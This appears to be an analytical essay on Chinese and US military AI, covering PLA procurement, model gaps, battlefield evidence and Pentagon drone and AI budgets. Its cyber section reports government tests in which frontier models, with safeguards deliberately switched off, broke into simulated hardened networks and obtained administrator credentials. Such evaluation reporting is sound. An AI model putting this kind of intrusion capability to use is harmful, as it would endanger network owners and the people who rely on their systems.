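Private firms also matter in the newer data, but the old arms makers remain important. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts. Yet eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutes with defence ties. Chinese companies can also hide their owners, so some of the firms counted as private probably have state ownership they did not report.

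Award notices mainly identify the sellers, but the 2026 study by Probasco and colleagues used more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which PLA units described what they wanted. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, calculate the orbits of satellites, or build a library of fake video and audio drawing on at least ten languages. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system.

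The PLA publishes these requests partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. Anything sensitive enough to need a trusted supplier is likely to be classified, so public records understate what the PLA spends. They are also a poor measure of what it uses, because requests and awards don't show whether a company delivered a working product or whether soldiers kept using it after the trial. The "AI-related" category is also broad and includes virtual-reality equipment and data storage as well as targeting software.

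### Chinese language models and the gap with American ones

The PLA has taken quickly to Chinese large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, found DeepSeek models in a dozen PLA tenders but could not verify every tender Jamestown had seen.

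McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) gives examples of Chinese military requests for systems using DeepSeek. One PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Another document called for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a unit in Anhui province wanted a training range for hackers that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Much of this is office work or similar intelligence work. The vehicle-command system would matter far more if it performed well, but the request does not show whether it did.

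These models are not far behind the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where a better model can add fairly directly to military power. Neither estimate covers models that American laboratories have built but not released.

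One cause of the narrow gap is distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one in the Arena ranking fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Elbaum considers the American lead in models vital to the Pentagon, but concedes that a military advantage requires more than the best model.

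A military may not even need the best general models. A navy hunting submarines would probably gain more from a small program trained on years of good sonar recordings than from the world's best chatbot. Where general models do help, a three-month lag is short compared with the time either military needs to approve software for classified networks, connect it to old equipment and train people to use it. If the Pentagon takes a year to install an American model and the PLA takes four months to install a Chinese one that is three months behind, Chinese officers will be using the better model. The opposite could just as easily happen. Probasco and colleagues likewise warn that America's lead in commercial models does not guarantee that its military will be better at using AI.

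Even a country with good models needs enough chips to run them widely. In 2024 a shortage of high-performance AI chips still constrained China's AI sector, according to the Department of War report, which describes efforts to get round it by stockpiling, smuggling through shell companies and building up domestic production. DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The PLA laboratory that requested export-controlled Nvidia chips in May 2025 wanted only sixteen, for research on how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors. McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware and argue for tighter export controls because of them, but they say they cannot judge the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from the documents.

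### The obstacles that Chinese writers describe

PLA researchers complain most about data. They have too little from underwater, where sensors have limited reach, and from complicated air battles. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has no recent combat of its own to learn from. The Chinese articles support Shanahan's caution in 2019 about treating China's data as military strength.

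PLA researchers propose collecting more data in exercises, standardising measurements across systems, and training models on simulated battles. Simulation helps when the designers understand what they are simulating, such as a missile's flight. It is much less reliable for predicting how an American admiral would behave, because the simulated admiral's behaviour reflects the designers' expectations.

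PLA planners also have good reason to worry about their networks, since an enemy could use system destruction warfare against China. Researchers are working to overcome narrow bandwidth, delays in sensor data, malicious interference and broken connections. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force, which Xi called a key pillar for building and running its network information system. Creating a new branch suggests that the leadership is committed to improving the networks but thinks much work remains.

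Another problem is knowing when to trust the software. Chinese writers worry about hallucinations, in which a model confidently states falsehoods, and about "information cocoons", in which officers stop looking beyond what the system shows them. They also expect AI to make mistakes no human would make, which a human supervisor might therefore miss. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's earlier review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, also reported doubts about testing and trustworthiness.

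The PLA's doubts about its officers make this worse. It uses the term "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected. It hopes decision-support systems will make up for some of these weaknesses. But officers who cannot judge a situation are less likely to notice when the software's assessment is wrong, so PLA writers call for much more training in AI.

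The Party's wish for control could both encourage and limit its use of military AI. Software that sends a full picture of the battle to headquarters should appeal to leaders who do not trust their field commanders. But if the enemy cuts the link to headquarters, people or machines at the front have to make the decisions, and CSET expected in 2021 that the PLA might give individual machines more autonomy for this reason. A party that insists on commanding the army may be reluctant to allow that. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles about making military AI "politically reliable", although other parts of the Chinese state regulate what AI may say about the PLA. They suggest that the PLA assumes its AI will be loyal.

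Recent purges have probably not made PLA officers more willing to make decisions on their own. Erickson (2026) notes in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon found the PLA was still progressing towards its 2027 goals despite the removal of many senior leaders. The PLA can build missiles on schedule during a purge, but persuading officers to experiment with unproven software and take responsibility for the results is likely to be harder.

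Some of these problems will ease sooner than others as AI improves. Wang and colleagues thought that automating the decisions in a kill chain would require a large jump in AI quality, but they were writing about the models of late 2025, and models have improved enormously since. Better models may well help with planning and with scarce or messy data. But better models alone will not provide sonar recordings that nobody has made, or determine how much a Party leader is willing to delegate.

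### Are these complaints a plea for money?

A sceptic in Washington could reply that Chinese researchers have reason to exaggerate their military's weaknesses. An engineer who wants funding for work on jamming will call it a serious unsolved problem, just as Robert Work would never tell Americans that they were ahead. Academic papers also tend to open with a problem because they go on to offer a solution. If self-interest is a reason to doubt American warnings, it is also a reason to doubt Chinese admissions of weakness.

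The complaints about the PLA are more credible where other evidence supports them. PLA units are paying for data collection, translation and basic data storage, as one would expect if the complaints were true. The Pentagon's analysts, who have no interest in making the PLA look weak, also found that Chinese uncrewed systems needed a lot of human help. And the complaints closely resemble those of Shanahan and Stanley about the US military, so the PLA would have to be unusually well run to have avoided the same problems.

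Some incentives also favour optimism. Chinese newspapers have reason to leave out weaknesses that would embarrass the Party, and a general who has promised Xi an intelligentized force has reason to report success. The obstacles are probably real, but Chinese articles are a poor guide to how severe they are or how quickly the PLA is overcoming them.

### What Chinese strategists fear from the United States

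Chinese officers had a similar fear several years before Shanahan expressed his. In November 2014 the Pentagon launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy, with Work as its leading advocate. The name referred to two earlier attempts to offset an enemy's advantage with technology. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons against larger Soviet armies in the 1950s, and on guided weapons and stealth in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2014 China and Russia had good guided missiles of their own, so the third attempt would use AI, autonomous machines and human-machine teams.

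Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS study of Chinese military writing on AI, found that PLA strategists were worried about the United States opening a new technological gap, and that American programmes had shaped their thinking. By 2025, Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's defence technology university, saw AI as a way for China to open a gap of its own, writing of "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

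PLA writers on "algorithmic warfare" commonly trace the phrase to Project Maven's official name and treat the project as an early sign that the Pentagon was using AI in war. Officials in Washington remember Maven largely for Google's withdrawal. When Google loosened its restrictions on military AI in 2025, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

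Some of this is propaganda. Researchers at the defence technology university raised a more revealing worry, that the spread of autonomous weapons would weaken whatever deters an unnamed "hegemonic country" from intervening abroad. The PLA's purchase requests suggest which American forces its planners take most seriously. Those that Probasco and colleagues read included many for finding submarines and tracking ships, and others for disrupting satellite communications. American submarines and satellites would be central to a war over Taiwan, and China would have reason to fear them whether or not they used AI. CSET noted in 2021 that the PLA regarded the United States as both its "strong enemy" and its role model in AI.

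### How likely is the force that Shanahan described?

The modest version of the first premise is sound. China has the ambition, the companies and the money to build AI into much of its military. Its best models are only months behind the best American ones, and the PLA has been experimenting with AI on a large scale since at least 2020.

By the early 2030s, China will probably have a force that uses AI heavily in some places and hardly at all in others, as the US military does today. The uses most likely to mature first are warehousing, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, surveillance of the seas around Taiwan, and drones, which China makes more cheaply than anyone else. The PLA looks unlikely to have all of these working together, with AI throughout command, supply and weapons, by the end of 2034. The main obstacles are organisational, so further progress in AI would help only in part.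 But AI has advanced so fast that nobody should be very confident about a forecast eight years ahead.

Public sources don't show whether the PLA already has good targeting software on classified networks, how much it spends on AI in total, or whether its swarms would keep working under attack. US intelligence agencies may know more about the software and the spending. Even the PLA may not know whether its swarms would keep working, because it has never used them in a war.

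The PLA also doesn't need the fully AI-enabled force in Shanahan's scenario to gain a military advantage. If it learned to find American submarines reliably in the waters around Taiwan, that one capability could matter more than AI in every other part of its force.

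## Would a force with AI defeat one without it?

Shanahan's scenario assumes that a military built around AI would beat one without it, chiefly because it would act faster. No war has tested this cleanly. In Ukraine both sides use some AI, and in the 2026 war with Iran the side with more AI also had far better aircraft, ships and missiles. The effect of AI is hard to separate from everything else in both wars, and the only other evidence comes from some experiments.

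### The argument about speed

Armed forces fight by repeating a cycle. They sense something, decide what to do about it, act, and then look again because the situation has changed. John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who popularized the idea, called the steps observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Suppose one side takes an hour to complete the cycle and the other takes ten minutes. Whenever the slower side acts, it is responding to hour-old information, and its enemy may have acted six times since. If machines cut the faster side's cycle to a few seconds, the slower side's orders will be out of date before its officers give them.

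But the cycle also includes flying, driving and waiting for a satellite to pass, and software does little to speed those up. For example, a force might be trying to hit a missile launcher that parks in a field and drives away after 40 minutes. The times below, in minutes, are invented.

| Step | No AI | AI planning | AI analysis and planning | No AI, weapon closer | AI analysis and planning, weapon closer |
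|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor takes and sends an image | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Analyst or software finds the launcher | 15 | 15 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Staff or software plans the strike | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Commander approves | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weapon flies to the target | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 60.5 | 46 | 55 | 21 |

AI makes the planning 40 times faster but shortens the whole cycle by only about a quarter. Even when AI also does the analysis, the weapon arrives six minutes after the launcher has left. Removing the commander would save only five of those six minutes, so the strike would still miss. Moving the weapon closer is not enough on its own, but when combined with AI, the weapon arrives with 19 minutes to spare. AI is therefore most useful to a force that already has its sensors and weapons in the right places.

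The speed argument is strongest where the physical steps take little time, as when a ship defends itself against a missile seconds away. It is much weaker for moving an army across a sea, where the physical steps take much longer.

### Dogfights in simulators and in the air

Quick decisions matter in a dogfight because the aircraft are already within range of each other. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, an AI agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position at all times, which no real sensor does, and the aircraft had only guns. Part of the agent's advantage came from making head-on attacks at close range, a risk that a human pilot would avoid and that training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

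By September 2023 DARPA and the Air Force were flying AI agents in a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The tests showed that an AI agent could dogfight safely in a real aircraft. DARPA did not publish who won, so the public results don't show whether an agent would beat a good pilot.

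Dogfights are also rare in modern air combat. Pilots mostly fire missiles at opponents they cannot see, and the side with the better radar, longer-ranged missiles or more aircraft nearby often wins. AI may help in these fights too, but fast reflexes matter less.

### Can AI plan a battle better than a staff?

The US Air Force has compared human planners with AI-aided ones in DASH, a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. In the second experiment, in summer 2025, crews matched weapons to targets. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human operators produced three in 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for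 a target under cloud.

The Department of War was more enthusiastic in its own account. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the software was about as accurate as the human crews. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. A batch of 6,000 plans would contain 1,800 bad ones at 70 per cent and 600 at 90 per cent. No staff can check 100 plans a minute, so the benefit depends on whether something can reliably pick out the few worth a commander's time.

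In the third experiment, later in 2025, human planners and AI tools drew up more complicated plans, such as how to get a bomber to its target with refuelling and electronic support. The humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

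These are large differences, but the second one compares the best machines with typical people. Organisers also added the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it, and the software had made mistakes involving weather a few months earlier. The Air Force saw no hallucinations this time, though Breaking Defense noted that planning algorithms had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. That is probably a fair description of the tools of 2025, but models have improved a great deal since.

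The Air Force again reported faster decisions in a 2026 battle-management test, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026). This is unsurprising because computers are well suited to planning under time pressure, and the speed argument is right about this step of the cycle. But a viable plan can still lose to an enemy who has a better one or has hidden what the planners needed to know.

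### Guidance and jamming in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine were originally remote-controlled, so both armies jam the radio link between drone and pilot. If the pilot has already picked a target on a screen, AI software on the drone can guide it over the last stretch after the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

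This may be the best battlefield evidence that AI helps win fights. The software helps because it keeps working when the enemy cuts the link, which has little to do with making decisions quickly.

Russian units also found a way around jamming that needs no AI. They fitted some drones with a spool of fibre-optic cable, which unwinds in flight and carries a signal that nobody can jam. The cable limits range and can snag, but it works well enough that Ukraine adopted it too. An army behind in software can sometimes get much of the same benefit from cheap hardware.

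AI has been less common in the war in Ukraine than people tend to assume. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* in mid-2026, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said he could not point to a true AI-enabled drone swarm anywhere. In Ukraine, he said, one operator might control five drones at once, and potentially up to ten. He expected AI use in drones to grow quickly over the next couple of years. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has so far kept an AI advantage long enough to break the other's lines.

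### What do 13,000 strikes on Iran show?

The war that the United States launched against Iran in late February 2026 comes closer to Shanahan's scenario, with the Americans as the side that had AI. Feldstein described the pace of more than 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in about 38 days as unmatched. But by the US Air Force's count, coalition aircraft hit nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before Maven. The comparison is inexact, because a large target can have several aim points and the 2003 coalition had an invading army to support. Still, the United States could clearly strike at something like this rate without machine learning.

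AI may have done more to reduce the number of people needed. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match the output of the 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But it is hard to say how much of that reduction came from AI. Maven draws on about 170 sources of information, and Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations event that it was "a fair question" how much of its work was AI and how much was ordinary software for combining data.

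Nobody has published an error rate for the strikes on Iran. Feldstein cited reports that the AI targeting systems Israel used in Gaza had an error rate of about 10 per cent. At that rate, 13,000 strikes would include about 1,300 mistakes, but the true figure for Iran could be much lower or higher. He and Shanahan wanted a proper review after the war, and Shanahan wanted it to compare people, machines and the two working together.

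One known mistake was the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Shanahan said he had few facts, but he suspected that people had failed to catch an out-of-date entry in a target database, which listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. He thought AI might have prevented the strike by flagging that public maps showed a school there. If he is right, the entry was already out of date when the cycle began, and a faster cycle would only have brought the strike sooner.

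The number of strikes is an even poorer measure of victory. Shanahan questioned the boasting about a thousand targets a day, because a commander might need to hit only ten "if they're the ten targets that collapses the regime". Iran gave up the conventional fight almost at once, and US forces quickly destroyed much of its military. Iran then used thousands of cheap drones, apparently without AI, against Gulf oil and gas plants, American radars and tanker aircraft, hotels and an Amazon data centre. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said at the same event that the attacks had probably set back Qatar's gas production for years. More than three months into the war, the two sides were in something like an uneasy ceasefire.

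So the side with AI won the battles that Iran did not contest, as it almost certainly would have without AI, but had trouble with those that Iran chose to fight. There is some evidence that AI reduced American losses. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, said one tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". The number of aircraft saved is a better measure than the number of strikes, because a saved aircraft is valuable whatever happens to the regime in Tehran.

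### Cyber operations

Cyber operations have few slow physical steps to limit what faster decisions can achieve. A hacker's commands cross the world in a fraction of a second, whereas a bomber needs hours to reach its target. AI has also advanced especially quickly in cyber operations.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to break all the way through its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about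 $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The models began on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for it, and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research systems. Nobody told them how to do this. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. But the conditions favoured them in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

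- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

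The simulated network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks. Real networks may be easier to enter in some ways, because they have careless users and forgotten old machines. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, but none in the top category.

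All this is strong evidence that a military with the best models could break into many more networks, far more cheaply, than one without them. It is weaker evidence that the military could win a war this way. Air defence networks are often cut off from the internet and run unusual equipment, and an attacker has to disable them at the right hour and keep them disabled. As the invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, Russian hackers knocked out thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's military relied on, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and held Kyiv.

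AI also helps defenders. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But for now, attackers probably benefit more. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that defenders, unlike intruders, have to keep the network running while they change it.

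By November the UK's cyber agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but they exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The organisations most at risk are therefore those slow to fix known flaws, and armed forces have many old systems that are difficult to update. A force that runs everything through AI and shared networks also gives an intruder more to attack.

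### How an enemy can blunt the advantage

Deception is the cheapest countermeasure. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA trial in which eight US Marines had to sneak up on a robot trained to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. Today's systems would do much better, but a wartime enemy will also try harder to deceive them. Decoys are a particular problem for a fast force, because if its software cannot tell a dummy launcher from a real one, the force will quickly find the dummies and waste missiles on them.

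Missiles are already scarce, and in war games that CSIS published in 2023, the United States usually ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week of a war over Taiwan. A system that finds ships twice as fast will use them up in half the time, unless it also chooses better targets. AI might help more in factories and shipyards. Stephen Ehikian, head of the software company C3 AI, said that shipyards building American submarines still schedule their work on hundreds of spreadsheets, according to the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). Ehikian sells software to fix this, but an extra submarine would help more in a long war than getting a plan 15 minutes sooner.

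Geography and tactics can also outweigh software. At the same forum, Adm. Samuel Paparo, speaking as commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said drones mostly favour the defender when both sides have them. An attacker traditionally wants about three times the defender's numbers, and Paparo thought drones might push that to 20 or even 100 times. If he is even roughly right, a PLA with excellent AI would still suffer extremely heavy losses landing an army on Taiwan. But Paparo also said drones were making long-range strikes cheaper, which helps the attacker, and AI seems to help attackers in cyber operations too, at least for now. AI probably favours attack in some kinds of fighting and defence in others.

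Rivals also copy what works. Iran gave Russia the designs and parts for its Shahed attack drones from about 2022, and Russia improved them in Ukraine. McAuliffe considered it credible that Russia was now supplying Iran with versions that had AI-enabled guidance. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange this kind of knowledge. When the United States uses AI successfully in a war, its rivals therefore also learn what to build.

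### Having a technology and using it well

History offers some support for the idea that a technological lead can be decisive. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of its own. But the technological gap between two large industrial powers is rarely that wide, and when both have a new technology, the one that organises itself around it tends to do better.

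In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. But most French tanks had no radio, and commanders spread many of them out to support infantry. Germany concentrated its tanks and coordinated them by radio with aircraft, and France fell in six weeks. German radar that summer was in some ways better than Britain's, but Germany had nothing comparable to the British system that carried radar reports to a central headquarters, sorted them and sent orders to fighter squadrons within minutes.

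By this standard the Pentagon started slowly. According to The War Zone, Emil Michael said that fewer than 50,000 of its 3 million people, under 2 per cent, used AI in their work in 2025. Some obstacles are human. In one DARPA test, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting airmen comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Persuading people to use AI is only worthwhile once it works, since pilots are right to distrust a bad assistant.

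### A brief lead or a lasting one

If two forces were identical except that one had AI, the one with AI would probably win. It would plan faster, waste fewer drones and break into more networks. The second premise is right to that extent. But both countries will have AI, so the more important question is how much a country would lose by being a year or two behind in particular uses.

The leader's advantage in software has been short. AISI reported success in every completed run against a hardened network less than eight months after it first reported success against a weak one. AISI also says open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier in its cyber tests. This fits the "fleeting upper hand" Shanahan expected in some areas much better than Esper's lasting one. Trained staff, good data and habits of working with machines take much longer to build and are harder to copy, so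 a lasting advantage is more likely to come from adoption.

A brief lead in AI can still matter if a war starts while it lasts. Its effects can also outlast it, since an intruder who uses the lead to break into a network may still be there months after the victim's models have caught up. The side that chooses when to fight can wait until it is ahead, and in a war over Taiwan that side would be China. This is the best reason for Americans to worry about falling even slightly behind. But to act on a lead, Beijing would have to know it was ahead and trust its untested software to keep working throughout the war.

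## How much has fear of China raised US military AI spending, and is it an arms race?

For several years after Shanahan described his 15-year scenario, the Pentagon's budget did not reflect the alarm. Its headline request for AI was $927 million for the 2020 financial year, $841 million for 2021 and $874 million for 2022. A US financial year starts the previous October, and the Pentagon writes its request months before that. The 2021 and 2022 requests came after Esper's speech about a decisive advantage lasting many years, yet both were smaller than the 2020 request, which came before it. Worry about China did lead to new organisations in this period. The Pentagon asked for large sums only later, when it also had other reasons to do so.

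### From the JAIC to a drone command

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt with Robert Work as vice-chair, recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. The Pentagon's headline request for 2025 was $1.8 billion, although the commission was probably including more kinds of spending.

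The worry had also spread beyond defence officials. In a 2019 debate, the Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, cited Yang's remark and argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve the country better.

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with its data office and two other digital teams to form the Chief Digital and AI Office. The teams' work overlapped, which was a good reason to merge them regardless of what China was doing.

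The Pentagon's Replicator programme is the clearest case of fear of China leading to a purchase. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous machines within two years, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million a year on it, roughly 0.06 per cent of the defence budget. By 2025 members of Congress were complaining about slow progress, and the programme had neither a permanent home nor steady funding, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

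DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026, and in April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for it in 2027. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calculated the increase as 24,070 per cent. That percentage is misleading because some of the money would previously have gone through other accounts. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" spending on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance.

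A fairer comparison covers drones across the whole department. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The nearest equivalent to that $16.5 billion total in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) is $74.2 billion, about four and a half times as much.

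The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would give this effort the permanent organization that Replicator lacked. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star commander, and plans to send President Trump a nominee by 7 January, Vincent reported. The command would have some of the powers of an armed service, but creating it requires legislation. Officials say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component.

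### What the figures count

"AI spending" has no standard definition, and the newest requests mix software with drones, data centres and shipping containers. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in 2027, a category that leaves out most drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", which includes drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the committee's draft spending bill, highlights only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

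| Financial year | Amount | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $90 million | The JAIC alone | Budget |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | The Pentagon's headline figure for AI | Request |
| 2026 | $225.9 million | DAWG alone | Received |
| 2026 | $16.5 billion | Autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons | Request |
| 2027 | $74.2 billion | Roughly the same categories, with $53.6 billion of it multi-year | Request |
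| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion of multi-year computing infrastructure | Request |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | The $53.6 billion and $46 billion above, plus $2.9 billion for other AI projects | Request |
| 2027 | $6.2 billion | Drone and counter-drone items that the Senate committee highlighted | Draft bill |

Most of the $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" is not for AI. The Pentagon would spend $16.9 billion on buying machines, $14.4 billion on defences against enemy drones at more than 250 sites, $13.5 billion on logistics, and $4.3 billion on people, training and upkeep. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent, would go to the software and interfaces that let the machines work together. Some of the purchased machines would also contain AI, but the budget does not show how much of their price is for AI.

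Even the computing figures differ. DefenseScoop found close to $30 billion in the 2027 request for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them, while the reconciliation request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure over several years. A journalist could accurately quote either figure, but readers would get quite different ideas of how much the Pentagon was spending.

Congress may never provide most of this money. All but $1 billion of the DAWG request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. In June Senator Mitch McConnell, who leads the Senate's defence spending panel, said another such bill was "really not an option", according to Breaking Defense. House Republican leaders were planning a bill in July with about $67 billion for defence instead of the $350 billion the Pentagon wanted (Axios' *House GOP's reconciliation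 3.0 push hits early road bumps* (2026)). By November Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)).

The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into its ordinary spending bill, but only $3 billion of the extra money was for DAWG. The bill may also pay for some autonomous aircraft under other headings. Even so, Congress looks likely to approve only a small part of the $74.2 billion. The bill had not become law by early December.

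### How much of the growth comes from China?

Growth in the overall budget explains only a small part of the increase in drone spending. The administration requested about 42 per cent more for the Pentagon in 2027. At that rate, the drone categories would have risen from $16.5 billion to about $23.4 billion. That accounts for about $7 billion of an increase of almost $58 billion, so the rest reflects a choice to favour drones.

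The officials who presented the request explained that choice mainly by pointing to recent wars. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney of the Joint Staff cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. The Department of War's mandatory budget overview justifies the drone money with "lessons learned from recent conflicts", and its AI section mentions "adversaries" without naming any. According to Vincent, Hegseth also cited "Ukraine's lesson" when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, describing that lesson as the need for a system that can adapt quickly.

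Other sources point more clearly to China. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators put China first among four increasingly aligned adversaries, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. They complained that the US military had been slow to learn from modern battlefields. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind.

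Officials' public justifications are weak evidence of their motives. They may have left China out in 2026 because Congress already had it in mind, or because the White House did not want to annoy Beijing at the time. They may have stressed China in 2019 and 2023 because that argument was the most likely to persuade Congress.

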